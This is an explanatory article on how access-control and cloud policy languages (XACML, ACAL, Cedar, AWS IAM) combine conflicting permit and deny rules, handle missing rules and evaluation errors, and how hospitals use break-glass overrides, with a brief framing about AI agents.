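# Rule-combining algorithms in access-control and network policy languages, and what they offer AI agents

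## Rules, requests and decisions: the parts of a policy

Access control determines who may do what with a computer system's data and services. When someone tries to open a file, the system checks the attempt against rules written by an administrator, then opens the file or refuses. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati stress in *Access Control* that no request may bypass this check. Firewalls apply the same kind of rules to network traffic, and network managers use such rules to control routers and services.

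In a large organisation, the information systems, human resources, legal and finance departments may each manage some of these rules, according to OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard that defines a language for writing them. Two rules can then conflict, with one permitting a request and the other denying it. The system still has to give one answer, so a policy language needs a fixed procedure, called a combining algorithm, for turning the results of several rules into a single decision.

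The question arises for AI agents too. These are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, and developers now check those actions against permit and deny rules, such as the ones in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide for users of Amazon's cloud platform. People also give agents standing instructions in ordinary language, meant to apply across tasks until someone changes them, and two of those can conflict just as two access rules can.

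### Rules and requests

A request describes one proposed action. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard format for such requests, requires a subject (who is asking), an action, and the resource it would act on. A request can also include a context, which holds circumstances such as the time of day. The subject is usually a person, but *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, also counts an autonomous service or application as a subject.

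A rule has an effect, either permit or deny. (Permit is called "allow" in many products, and deny is called "forbid" in some.) A rule also has a scope, which is the set of subjects, actions and resources it covers. It may have a condition as well, such as that the request comes during business hours. The rule applies to a request that falls within its scope and meets its condition, if it has one.

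Most rules refer to attributes rather than named individuals. Attributes are recorded facts about the subject, the resource or the circumstances. In an example from Hu and colleagues, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse practitioner gets access as soon as the hospital records their job and department, without anyone editing the rule. However, people can write rules about groups without considering that someone may later belong to two of them at once.

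A policy is a collection of rules, or of smaller policies, with a stated way of combining their results. It also persists; Damianou, Bandara and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* that a one-off command to perform an action is not a policy. They also separate rules about what a subject may do from obligations, which specify what a subject must do when some event occurs.

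Here is a small policy with a conflict in it. A company has three rules about its project files:

- R1 permits anyone with an account to read files in /projects.
- R2 denies contractors the files in /projects/merger.
- R3 permits the audit team to read files in /projects/merger.

Dana, a contractor on the audit team, has an account and asks to read one of the merger files. All three rules apply.

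Each rule is reasonable. R1 saves the company from listing every reader of every project. R2 makes an exception to R1, which is the usual reason for having deny rules. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati give the example of a group of a thousand users in which everyone but Bob should have access. With only permit rules, an administrator has to write a separate permit for each of the other members. With deny rules as well, the administrator needs only a permit for the group and a deny for Bob. But an exception contradicts the general rule, so conflicts are to be expected in any language that allows exceptions of this kind.

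### Deciding and enforcing

Policy languages commonly divide the work between two components. The policy enforcement point sits in front of the resource, for instance inside a file server or a mail system, and allows or blocks access. The policy decision point holds the policy and computes the decision. In Dana's case, the file server sends the decision point a request naming Dana, the action of reading, and the file. The decision point looks up what it needs, perhaps in the staff directory, and finds that Dana is a contractor and belongs to the audit team. It evaluates the three rules, combines their results and returns a decision, which the file server carries out.

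The division lets a company write one policy for many systems to consult. Two pieces of software, possibly from different vendors, also each affect what happens to Dana. The decision point's answer settles the matter only if the enforcement point can carry it out.

### Why permit and deny are not enough

R2 denies contractors access to one folder, so it does not cover a request from an ordinary employee. If R2 could return only permit or deny, a deny would lock out everybody, not just contractors, and a permit would give everyone but contractors access to anything they asked for, including the payroll. Rules therefore have a third result, Not Applicable, for requests they do not cover. In the OASIS scheme, a rule returns its own effect if its scope matches and its condition is true, and Not Applicable if either fails, so it can never return the opposite effect.

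The fourth result, Indeterminate, is for a rule that the decision point could not evaluate, perhaps because the staff directory is offline or the rule contains a syntax error. Like Not Applicable, it is neither a permit nor a deny, but not knowing whether Dana is a contractor is different from knowing that Dana is not one. If the system treats the two results alike, it ignores R2 when the company's records are unavailable. OASIS describes a policy that permits access unless the subject is a credit risk, and warns that in some environments subjects can use privacy controls to withhold that fact. Keeping Indeterminate separate also lets the decision point return a list of the attributes it lacked, so that the enforcement point can supply them and try again.

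A missing fact does not always lead to Indeterminate, though. In XACML, an attribute is optional unless the rule writer marks it as required, and a missing optional value in a rule's scope fails to match. If employment status is optional in R2 and Dana's is missing from the records, R2 returns Not Applicable, and the result does not show that a prohibition was left out.

A whole policy returns one of the same four results, so policies can be nested inside larger policies. The designer of the language or the author of the policy must decide what to do when rules disagree, when no rule applies, and when a rule cannot be evaluated. These three choices are independent, though people often confuse them by using a phrase like "deny by default" for all of them.

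### When rules disagree

There are three basic procedures for resolving conflicts between rules. Under deny-overrides, any applicable deny beats every permit. Under permit-overrides, any applicable permit beats every deny. Under first-applicable, the rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the result.

For Dana, R1 returns Permit, R2 returns Deny and R3 returns Permit, whatever the combining algorithm or rule order. Deny-overrides denies the request because of R2. Permit-overrides permits it because either R1 or R3 is enough. First-applicable permits it if the order is R1, R2, R3, because it stops at R1, and denies it if R2 comes first.

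It helps to put two other people next to Dana. All three have accounts and ask to read the same merger file.

| Who asks | R1 | R2 | R3 | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable: R1, R2, R3 | First-applicable: R2, R1, R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, contractor on the audit team | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Contractor not on the audit team | Permit | Deny | Not Applicable | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
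| Employee not on the audit team | Permit | Not Applicable | Not Applicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

Under permit-overrides, R2 has no effect on read requests from account holders, because R1 already permits them. Listing R1 first has the same result. Under deny-overrides, R3 has no effect for account holders, because it cannot help contractors and employees do not need it.

Perhaps the company meant that contractors should stay out of the merger files unless they are auditors. Of the algorithms described so far, only first-applicable, with the rules in the order R3, R2, R1, gives that result. But perhaps the legal department meant that no contractor should see the files, not even an auditor. In that case deny-overrides is right, and R3 was a mistake or was meant for employees. The three rules are compatible with both intentions. A combining algorithm guarantees a single answer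 but not the intended one, so somebody has to choose the algorithm with the intention in mind.

Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati list other schemes, which settle a conflict by an explicit priority number, by who granted the authorization, by when they granted it, or by which rule is more specific. They conclude that none is "the perfect solution", since there are situations each scheme does not fit. A policy can also apply several schemes in turn, using one to resolve the conflicts another leaves.

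### When no rule applies

If an ordinary employee asks to delete a file in /projects, all three rules return Not Applicable, because R1 and R3 cover only reading and R2 covers only contractors. Deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable all return Not Applicable too. The default decision then determines whether the employee can delete the file.

Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati call this gap incompleteness, which they distinguish from inconsistency, where two rules disagree. They describe the two usual ways to fill the gap: a closed policy denies whatever no rule permits, and an open policy allows whatever no rule denies. Most systems use closed policies, and open policies are used mostly where the need for protection is weak.

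An open default is also safe only if every request matches the rules as their author expected. OASIS points out that web servers accept many spellings of the same address, for example with a percent sign and a number in place of a letter. If the system treats Not Applicable as a permit, and a deny rule recognises only the ordinary spelling of /projects/merger, a request with another spelling gets through. With a closed default, a request whose spelling the permit rules don't recognise is refused, and the user will notice and complain.

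A request can be denied because a rule forbids it or because no rule permits it, and the person asking sees the same result either way. The policy language Cedar calls the first an explicit deny and the second an implicit deny. Whoever has to fix the problem needs to know which one occurred, because adding a permit rule fixes an implicit deny but, under deny-overrides, has no effect on an explicit one.

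### When a rule cannot be evaluated

Suppose the staff directory is offline when Dana asks for the merger file, but the list of audit team members is still available. This time R2 requires the employment status attribute to be present, so the rules return Permit, Indeterminate and Permit. Permit-overrides still permits the request, because one Permit is enough. First-applicable permits it if R1 is first in the list and returns Indeterminate if R2 is. XACML's version of deny-overrides also returns Indeterminate, because R2 might have returned Deny.

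Cedar handles the same situation differently. Its documentation lists three principles: deny unless some rule permits, let any forbid override every permit, and ignore a rule whose evaluation produces an error. The first two are as cautious as such principles can be, but under the third, if R2 fails with an error, R1 still applies and Dana gets the file. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the decision is the one that would follow if the failed rule did not exist, and the developers debated other ways of handling errors. They rely on a tool to catch such faults earlier by checking each rule against a description of the expected data. Among other things, it detects a rule that uses an optional attribute without first testing whether the attribute is there. Rules that pass the check do not fail at run time, provided that the requests and the stored data match the description. If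 an author skips the check, a forbid rule may fail at run time, and it then does not override any permit.

If the final result is Indeterminate or Not Applicable, the enforcement point decides whether to allow access. The OASIS standard defines a deny-biased enforcement point, which allows access only on a permit, and a permit-biased one, which refuses access only on a deny. It also defines a base version, whose behaviour in these two cases it leaves undefined. A security note in the standard is written as if every enforcement point must refuse access without an explicit permit, but the requirements impose this only on the deny-biased version. So with the directory offline and deny-overrides in force, Dana's request fails at one file server and succeeds at another, though both conform to the standard.

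Gazitt and colleagues close this gap by allowing only two answers between the components, true and false, with false returned when evaluating a request fails. Their format leaves the policy language open, so a decision point may still use all four results internally, but it has to reduce them to true or false before it replies. Unless it adds a reason in an optional field, the file server cannot tell whether Dana was refused because of R2 or because the directory was down.

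## How XACML combines rules, and what version 3.0 changed

XACML became a standard in February 2003. OASIS approved version 2.0 two years later and version 3.0 in January 2013. Policy authors write XACML policies in XML and choose combining algorithms from a standard set or define their own. The standard includes pseudo-code for each standard algorithm, so anyone can work out the exact result for any mixture of permits, denies and errors. A researcher who analysed version 2.0 this way found mistakes in how it handled errors, and version 3.0 corrects them.

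XACML policies form a tree. Rules belong to a policy, policies belong to a policy set, and a policy set can belong to a larger one. Each policy and policy set names its own combining algorithm, so a company can use first-applicable inside one department's policy and deny-overrides to combine the departments' policies. Suppose the company in the earlier example divides its rules among departments. IT keeps R1, the general permit for account holders, legal keeps R2, the ban on contractors, and the audit office keeps R3, the audit team's permit. A policy set combines the three one-rule policies.

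### Deny-overrides in version 2.0

Version 2.0 had two forms of deny-overrides, one for the rules in a policy and one for the policies in a policy set. Each is a list of tests, and the first test that succeeds gives the result. OASIS still includes both in version 3.0, as "legacy" algorithms:

| Test | Combining rules | Combining policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any Deny: return Deny | Any Deny: return Deny |
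| 2 | Any deny rule is Indeterminate: return Indeterminate | Any policy is Indeterminate: return Deny |
| 3 | Any Permit: return Permit | Any Permit: return Permit |
| 4 | Any permit rule is Indeterminate: return Indeterminate | Otherwise: return Not Applicable |
| 5 | Otherwise: return Not Applicable | |

When Dana makes the same request with the staff directory offline, R1 and R3 return Permit and R2 returns Indeterminate. If the company keeps all three rules in one policy, test 2 gives Indeterminate. If each department keeps its own policy, the legal department's policy returns Indeterminate and the policy set turns that into Deny. The results differ even though the rules, the request and the algorithm's name are the same.

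The test that refuses Dana can also shut out people whom no rule denies. Suppose the staff directory is working, the list of audit team members is offline, and an ordinary employee asks for a merger file. R1 returns Permit, R2 returns Not Applicable and R3 returns Indeterminate. R3 is a permit rule, so it could not have denied the request whatever the missing list contained. The employee gets the file if the rules are in one policy, but if they are in three policies, the audit office's policy returns Indeterminate and the policy set returns Deny. So an outage in a list that the company uses only to grant access would lock every employee out of the merger files.

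This happens because the algorithm can look up whether a failed rule is a permit rule or a deny rule, but a policy has no effect of its own to look up. When the audit office's policy returns Indeterminate, the result doesn't show that the policy contains only a permit rule, so the policy set treats the error as a possible deny.

The permit-overrides algorithm for policies had a different flaw. It checked for a Permit first, then a Deny, then an Indeterminate. If one policy denied a request and another failed, it returned Deny, even though the failed policy might have returned a Permit that would have overridden the Deny.

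### The committee's discussion in 2008

Erik Rissanen, who edited version 3.0, took up both problems on the mailing list of OASIS's XACML committee in October 2008. To tell whether an error matters, Rissanen suggested replacing the Indeterminate with each result it might have been and working out the overall decision each time. If the decision depends on the replacement, the algorithm should return Indeterminate.

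For Dana, R2 might have been Deny, which would make the overall decision Deny, or Not Applicable, which would make it Permit, so Indeterminate is the right result. For the ordinary employee, R3 might have been Permit or Not Applicable. The overall decision is Permit either way, so the algorithm can safely return Permit despite the error.

Rissanen had two reasons for wanting errors passed up when they matter. If the algorithm hides them, nobody may notice that a policy is failing. An attacker might also cause errors deliberately, for instance by interrupting the service that supplies attributes, to force a particular decision. A firm Deny can also do harm where availability is critical. The owner of such a system may have set its enforcement point to allow access on an Indeterminate, but the enforcement point can't do that if the algorithm has already converted the Indeterminate to a Deny.

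Rissanen proposed a small repair to both algorithms for policies, in which an Indeterminate would rank directly after the overriding effect and would stay an Indeterminate. That gives the right result for Dana. The ordinary employee would get an Indeterminate instead of a Deny, which is better but still fails Rissanen's own test.

Rich Levinson, a committee member from Oracle, first argued that the algorithm for rules was the faulty one. He wanted a deny rule that could not be evaluated to count as a Deny, so that nobody could reverse a decision by withholding an attribute. Rissanen answered that this would copy the mistake from policies to rules. Levinson then suggested that a policy returning Indeterminate should also report whether its rules were all permits, all denies or a mixture. Another member, Daniel Engovatov, objected that the language deliberately separated effects from decisions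 so that policy authors could handle errors explicitly.

Olav Bandmann, a colleague of Rissanen's at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS), had suggested something equivalent to Levinson's proposal a couple of years earlier, during the formal analysis of XACML that first uncovered the errors. Bandmann's version attached to each Indeterminate the set of results it could have been. He and Rissanen had not taken it to the committee because they expected it to be too controversial. In *Combining algorithm combining orders*, a reply to Levinson, Rissanen agreed that the proposals were the same thing under different names, but doubted that the lost information was a big concern in practice or worth a more complex standard.

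### How version 3.0 keeps track of errors

Version 3.0 adopted the idea anyway. It has three kinds of Indeterminate, with letters in braces for the effects that the error may be hiding:

- Indeterminate{P} could have been a Permit, but not a Deny.
- Indeterminate{D} could have been a Deny, but not a Permit.
- Indeterminate{DP} could have been either.

Any of them could also have been Not Applicable. A failed permit rule returns Indeterminate{P} and a failed deny rule returns Indeterminate{D}. With the kinds recorded, one procedure serves for both rules and policies. Deny-overrides now has seven tests, and again the first that succeeds gives the result:

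1. If any result is Deny, return Deny.
2. If any result is Indeterminate{DP}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If any result is Indeterminate{D} and another is Permit or Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If any result is Indeterminate{D}, return Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any result is Permit, return Permit.
6. If any result is Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, return Not Applicable.

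Permit-overrides is the mirror image. It has the same seven tests with Permit and Deny exchanged, and with {P} and {D} exchanged.

In Dana's case, R2 returns Indeterminate{D} and R1 returns Permit, so test 3 gives Indeterminate{DP}. For the ordinary employee's request, R1 returns Permit and R3 returns Indeterminate{P}, so test 5 gives Permit. Both results are the same whether the company keeps the rules in one policy or in three, provided the departments' policies use deny-overrides or permit-overrides internally. For rules in a single policy, the new procedure makes the same decisions as the old one, apart from the letters. The decision point uses the letters internally and sends the enforcement point one of the four plain results.

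### The other four algorithms

The remaining algorithms do not use the three kinds of Indeterminate.

| Algorithm | Combines | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| First-applicable | Rules or policies | Take them in the listed order. Skip any that return Not Applicable, and return the first other result, including an Indeterminate. If none is left, return Not Applicable. |
| Only-one-applicable | Policies only | Check the scope of each policy. If none applies, return Not Applicable. If more than one applies, or if checking a scope causes an error, return Indeterminate. If exactly one applies, return its result. |
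| Deny-unless-permit | Rules or policies | If any result is Permit, return Permit. Otherwise, return Deny. |
| Permit-unless-deny | Rules or policies | If any result is Deny, return Deny. Otherwise, return Permit. |

Only-one-applicable treats overlap as an error. If two policies apply to a request, the result is Indeterminate even if both would permit it. The algorithm suits a company that intends exactly one policy to cover each request and wants to know when that isn't the case.

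First-applicable is the same in both versions, and it fails Rissanen's test. With the rules in the order R3, R2, R1 and the audit list offline, the ordinary employee's request stops at R3 with an Indeterminate, because first-applicable doesn't evaluate the rules after a failed one. If the list had been available, the employee would have got the file through either R3 or R1, so the failure should not have affected the decision.

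This also undoes part of the improvement when policies are nested. The standard requires algorithms that track the three kinds to treat a plain Indeterminate as Indeterminate{DP}. Suppose the audit office's one-rule policy uses first-applicable and the policy set uses deny-overrides. With the audit list offline, the policy set returns Indeterminate{DP}, as if the audit office's policy might have denied the employee's request. The result again omits the fact that the policy could only permit. An author who wants the benefit of version 3.0 has to use deny-overrides or permit-overrides at the lower levels too.

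Version 3.0 added deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny. OASIS recommends them particularly for the top of the tree, because they always return either Permit or Deny. Their names are easy to misread. Deny-unless-permit is a form of permit-overrides, in which a single Permit beats any number of Denies and the result is Deny in all other cases. Permit-unless-deny gives priority to Deny, but permits the request if every rule fails or none applies.

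### Dana's request under every algorithm

The next table shows the result of Dana's request when her employment status is unavailable. Where each department has its own policy, that policy combines its rules with deny-overrides, and the algorithm in the left-hand column combines the three policies.

| Algorithm | Version 2.0, rules in one policy | Version 2.0, one policy per department | Version 3.0, either arrangement |
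|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Deny | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, R1 or R3 first | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, R2 first | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Only-one-applicable | Not available for rules | Indeterminate | Indeterminate (policies only) |
| Deny-unless-permit | Did not exist | Did not exist | Permit |
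| Permit-unless-deny | Did not exist | Did not exist | Permit |

Most of the Permits in the table do not depend on the outage. Permit-overrides, deny-unless-permit and the first-applicable orders that begin with R1 or R3 would also give Dana the file with the directory working. Under permit-unless-deny, however, Dana gets the file only when the directory is offline, because R2 returns Deny when the directory is working and no rule does when it is offline. A policy author might well choose this algorithm because it puts denies first, but under it a prohibition holds only while the system can evaluate it. Anyone who can interrupt the directory, or withhold the fact that the rule depends on, can remove the prohibition.

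Version 3.0 has no new algorithm that both gives priority to denies and refuses on error, but an author can get that behaviour by nesting two algorithms. The three departmental policies go into an inner policy set that uses deny-overrides, and that set is the only member of an outer set that uses deny-unless-permit. For Dana, the inner set returns Indeterminate{DP}, which the outer set turns into Deny. For the ordinary employee with the audit list offline, both sets return Permit. Version 2.0's algorithm for policies refused both requests.

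Rissanen had argued for this arrangement in 2008. Algorithms at the lower levels should pass errors up, since another policy without an error may still settle the matter, and an algorithm near the top can then filter out any errors that remain. The drawback is that the file server receives an ordinary Deny, with no indication that an error caused it. The inner policy set is also essential. If the three departmental policies are placed directly under deny-unless-permit, the IT department's Permit is enough to let Dana in, even when the legal department's policy returns Deny.

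### Ordered, legacy and optional algorithms

XACML also has algorithms called ordered-deny-overrides and ordered-permit-overrides. They make the same decisions as the ordinary versions, but evaluate rules or policies in the order the author listed them. The order can affect which obligations are returned with a decision. Obligations are operations that the enforcement point should perform along with the decision, such as notifying the legal department. Deny-overrides stops at the first Deny, and the ordinary version may evaluate the rules in any order. If two rules deny the same request but carry different obligations, the enforcement point may receive the obligations of either rule. The ordered version makes it predictable which ones it receives.

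Version 3.0 keeps the legacy algorithms alongside the new ones, under different identifiers. A policy set that names the old identifier still converts every Indeterminate to a Deny. Companies can therefore move their policies to version 3.0 without changing how those policies behave, but two policy sets in the same system can both use "deny-overrides" and treat the same failure differently. The only visible difference is the version number inside the identifier, 1.0 for the old algorithm and 3.0 for the new one, so anyone reviewing a XACML policy has to read the identifier in full.

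One further algorithm, on-permit-apply-second, is optional. As OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) explains, its main purpose is to attach a condition to a whole policy. In version 3.0 the scope of a policy can compare attributes only with fixed values, so an author can't limit a policy to cases where the person asking is the owner of the resource. On-permit-apply-second takes two or three policies and works like an "if-then-else" statement in a programming language:

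- If the first policy returns Permit, the result is whatever the second policy returns.
- If the first returns Deny, Not Applicable or Indeterminate{D}, the result is whatever the third policy returns, or Not Applicable if there is no third.
- If the first returns Indeterminate{P} or Indeterminate{DP}, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.

The company could use it to apply one policy to contractors and another to everybody else, with a first policy that returns Permit only for contractors. If Dana's status is unavailable, the first policy returns Indeterminate{P}, and the algorithm evaluates neither of the other two. An Indeterminate{D} does not stop the algorithm, because it means the first policy could not have returned Permit and so would not have selected the second.

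### ACAL, the proposed successor

The XACML committee is working on a successor. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) describes it as an evolution of XACML 3.0 that no longer depends on XML. Policy authors will be able to write in XML or in two other common text formats for data, JSON and YAML. XACML continues as version 4.0, the XML form of the new language. OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026) record that the committee's three voting members unanimously approved the drafts and sent them for a 30-day public review. As of early December 2026, the drafts had not reached a later stage.

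ACAL merges policies and policy sets into a single construct that can hold both rules and smaller policies. One set of seven algorithms replaces the separate sets for rules and policies: deny-overrides and permit-overrides, each with its ordered variant, first-applicable, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny. Deny-overrides and permit-overrides keep their seven tests from version 3.0. ACAL drops only-one-applicable and the legacy algorithms, so a company that still relies on the old treatment of errors will have to rewrite its policies to move to ACAL. A policy's scope can now be any true-or-false expression, which removes one reason to use on-permit-apply-second.

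First-applicable still returns a plain Indeterminate, which deny-overrides must still treat as a possible deny. XACML 3.0 requires the policy author to state, for each attribute lookup, whether a missing attribute is an error. ACAL makes this setting optional, and by default a missing attribute is not an error. If R2 omits the setting and Dana's status is missing, R2 can return Not Applicable, just as it can in XACML when the attribute is marked optional, and deny-overrides then permits the request. The three kinds of Indeterminate do not help, because no rule has returned an Indeterminate.

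## Deny by default and deny-overrides: the case for and against

Most systems deny a request that no rule permits (deny by default), and many also let any deny override every permit (deny-overrides). People tend to defend both as the safe choice, but the best-known argument for deny by default does not apply to deny-overrides.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, which they traced to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses access unless some rule grants it. They argued that this is safer because in a large system nobody thinks carefully about every object. They also argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse people who should get in,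 and they complain, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go undetected.

This is an argument for a closed policy, but it does not address what should happen when a permit and a deny both apply. A system that follows the principle strictly doesn't need deny rules, and with only permits there is nothing to override. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the list, notes that most file permissions work by granting access, though Windows adds a separate right to deny.

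If anything, the point about mistakes counts against relying on deny rules. Suppose the legal department mistypes the folder name in R2, the rule that keeps contractors out of the merger files. R2 then applies to nothing, R1 permits every contractor with an account, and no one complains. Deny-overrides does not help, because it gives priority only to denies that apply.

### Which rules have any effect

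The two defaults and the two overrides algorithms give four combinations. For a single list of rules that all evaluate without error, a request succeeds under these conditions:

| | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Closed default | Some permit applies and no deny does | Some permit applies |
| Open default | No deny applies | Some permit applies, or no deny does |

With a closed default and permit-overrides, deny rules never change the outcome, because a request succeeds exactly when a permit covers it. Likewise, permit rules never change the outcome with an open default and deny-overrides.

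If a company denies by default, its deny rules have an effect only when they can override a permit. Deny-overrides is the simplest scheme that allows this, which seems a better reason to adopt it than the principle of fail-safe defaults.

### The case for deny-overrides

Deny-overrides gives each party a veto. The legal department can write R2 without reading the IT department's or the audit office's rules, and no permit that either of them adds later will let a contractor in. Under permit-overrides, the legal department would have to check every permit in the company, and check again whenever someone added one.

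Adding a deny also never widens access. With a closed default, the allowed requests are those that some permit covers and no deny covers, so a new deny can only shrink that set or leave it unchanged. An administrator dealing with a break-in can therefore add one immediately, without studying the rest of the policy. At worst, someone loses access they needed.

Finally, the order of the rules doesn't matter under deny-overrides, as *Evaluation logic* states for AWS. That helps when several teams write rules and nobody controls the combined list. Permit-overrides has the same property, so this is an argument for deny-overrides only over first-applicable.

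### How AWS evaluates a request

AWS IAM (Identity and Access Management), the permission system of Amazon's cloud, combines rules in several ways, including deny-overrides. Customers keep their resources in accounts, and a company can arrange its accounts in a tree, with organisational units between the root and the accounts. Service control policies (SCPs) limit what users in those accounts may do, while resource control policies (RCPs) limit what anyone may do to the accounts' resources.

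For a request within one account, AWS (2025) gives this sequence:

1. Look through all the applicable policies, of every type, for a deny that covers the request. If there is one, the decision is Deny.
2. Check the RCPs and then the SCPs, if the company uses them. Each type must contain an allow for the request.
3. Check any policy attached to the resource itself, such as a storage bucket. For some kinds of user, an allow here settles the matter.
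4. Check the policies attached to the user, the user's groups or the user's role. For most resources, an allow either here or in step 3 is enough.
5. Check the permissions boundary, an optional cap on one user or role. If there is one, it must allow the action.
6. Check the session policy, an optional cap on temporary credentials. If there is one, it must allow the action too.

Only step 1 uses deny-overrides. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the other steps as unions and intersections. Policies attached to users and policies attached to resources form a union, so either kind can grant access. The caps intersect with that union, so each cap must also allow the action.

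Suppose the company keeps the merger files in a storage bucket, with R1 and R3 attached to users and R2 in an SCP. When Dana, the contractor on the audit team, asks for a file, the code finds R2's deny in step 1 and stops. For an ordinary employee, it finds no deny and R1 supplies the allow in step 4, so the request succeeds if the caps permit it.

An organisation can thus restrict its users by denying something or by not allowing it, and the effects differ. If a bucket's policy grants access directly to a user, a permissions boundary that omits the bucket does not stop that user, but an explicit deny does.

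AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that a request needs an allow at every level of the tree, from the root down to the account, and that a deny at any level blocks it. AWS also warns against relying on allows alone, because a broad allow can override a narrower one. For example, R3 permits only the audit team to access the merger files, but it restricts nobody while R1 permits everyone.

A veto can shut down an account without anyone having decided to do so. In one of AWS's worked scenarios, the root of an organisation denies the storage service, S3, and one organisational unit allows only S3. An account in that unit can't use any services, though each policy might be reasonable by itself.

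### What goes wrong

Under deny-overrides, nobody can make an exception to a deny by adding a permit, which is why R3 does not help Dana. The audit office has to persuade the legal department to change R2. If legal is slow or doesn't understand what the auditors need, an easy fix is to delete R2 or narrow it until the complaints stop, but that also admits contractors who have nothing to do with the audit.

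Deny-overrides can also leave people unaware that a permit they wrote has no effect. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, describe this problem in systems that let patients decide who sees their medical records. These systems often use XACML, which resolves conflicts only when a request arrives. If a patient stores a permit that contradicts an earlier deny, deny-overrides resolves the conflict at each request without the patient learning that the permit is ineffective. Muslim and Grégoire propose checking each new instruction against the existing ones before it takes effect.

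A mistaken deny can also stop work that everyone agrees should go on. In *We are ALL denied access to EVERYTHING*, a post on AWS's question-and-answer site, a user describes writing a deny to restrict a single server. The deny ended up in an existing policy that applied to all the administrators, and afterwards none of them could use anything on AWS, or even file a support ticket. The reply advised logging in as the account's root user, which has full access to it.

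AWS's *How do I regain access to my Amazon S3 bucket* deals with a similar mistake, a bucket policy that denies everyone. Administrator rights are not enough to undo it, and AWS's support staff cannot change the policy. If nobody can meet the conditions for getting past the deny, the customer needs either the root user or the organisation's management account. In November 2024, AWS added a way for companies to delete such policies centrally (AWS, 2024). The existence of a standing procedure suggests that the mistake is fairly common, but AWS gives no numbers. Lockouts at individual customers are also weaker evidence than a large public outage would be.

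No permit can override a deny, so the recovery procedures depend on identities that can remove it. An SCP can restrict the root users of the accounts it applies to, but Towards the Cloud, a guide to AWS, notes that the management account is exempt. A company that adopts deny-overrides needs a similarly exempt identity and has to guard that identity's login carefully.

### Emergencies and break-glass access

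Hospitals have the most experience with access rules that staff must sometimes override. Many of their record systems have a "break-glass" function, named after the glass over a fire alarm. It lets a doctor or nurse without permission open a record in an emergency, knowing that the system will log it and that they may have to justify it.

It is tempting to conclude that hospitals need permits that beat denies. The design by Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces*, suggests otherwise. It sorts requests into four groups:

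- ordinary access, such as doctors reading their own patients' records;
- denials, which no emergency can bypass;
- planned exceptions, such as a nurse on duty reading the records of patients entering the trauma ward;
- everything else, which the system always grants and logs.

Supervisors read the log and write new rules from it. In an example from Ardagna and colleagues, an employee who cleans surgical equipment looks up a patient's disease to choose a cleaning protocol. No rule covers the request, so the system grants and logs it, and the supervisor adds a rule permitting it. If the employee also looked at the patient's personal data, the supervisor could add a rule denying that access.

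In this design, breaking the glass allows access without a permit but never overrides an explicit deny. The need for it is an argument against deny by default, and so against applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle where refusing access can kill someone. It is an argument against deny-overrides only if the hospital has written a deny that should not apply in an emergency.

In *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues measured how people used a break-the-glass function at Hospital S. João in Portugal. The hospital authorised 11 doctors to read reports containing genetic information. Any other doctor saw a warning and could go ahead after giving a reason, and the doctor's superior received a weekly summary. Over 15 weeks in 2009, doctors outside the group tried to open such reports 385 times. They went ahead 208 times and turned back the other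 177.

A warning with consequences attached deterred almost half the attempts without blocking any. Farinha and colleagues report that access by doctors outside the group fell to 11% of the available genetic reports, from 17% in the same weeks of 2008. The 11% appears to include attempts that doctors abandoned, which would make the real fall larger. Some doctors may also have mistaken the warning for a software error and tried several times, so the number of attempts is uncertain.

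Other hospitals had less success. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital where staff used exceptions routinely. The log was too large, and the reasons staff gave too uninformative, to check for misuse. The review *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures from Norway, where about 45% of users had authorised themselves and had opened about half of 100,000 patient records that way. When people use an override this often, the system in effect permits access by default.

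Writing better rules in advance would reduce the need for overrides, but even rules that clinicians write themselves may seem too strict to them at the bedside. In *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT*, Wang, Smith and Gettinger gave 164 hospital staff 13 questions about who should have access to records. One group considered each question as an abstract policy matter, and the other imagined being in the situation. Those who imagined the situation favoured looser access than the other group on seven questions and tighter access on two, with no significant difference on the other four. Wang and colleagues had also seen medical organisations give up on access rules, allow everything and hope that audits would catch abuse.

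More recent proposals limit what an override can reach. Muslim and Grégoire would guarantee the patient and the record's author access regardless of other rules, since deny by default can otherwise shut out the doctor who wrote the record. In emergencies, their system checks readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen and releases only the parts relevant to the patient's condition. So far they have tested it only in simulations. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) objects to emergency accounts that hold their powers permanently, because attackers can take them over. It recommends accounts that can only request temporary access, which several people must approve, though this suits a company with a failed server better than a hospital with an unconscious patient.

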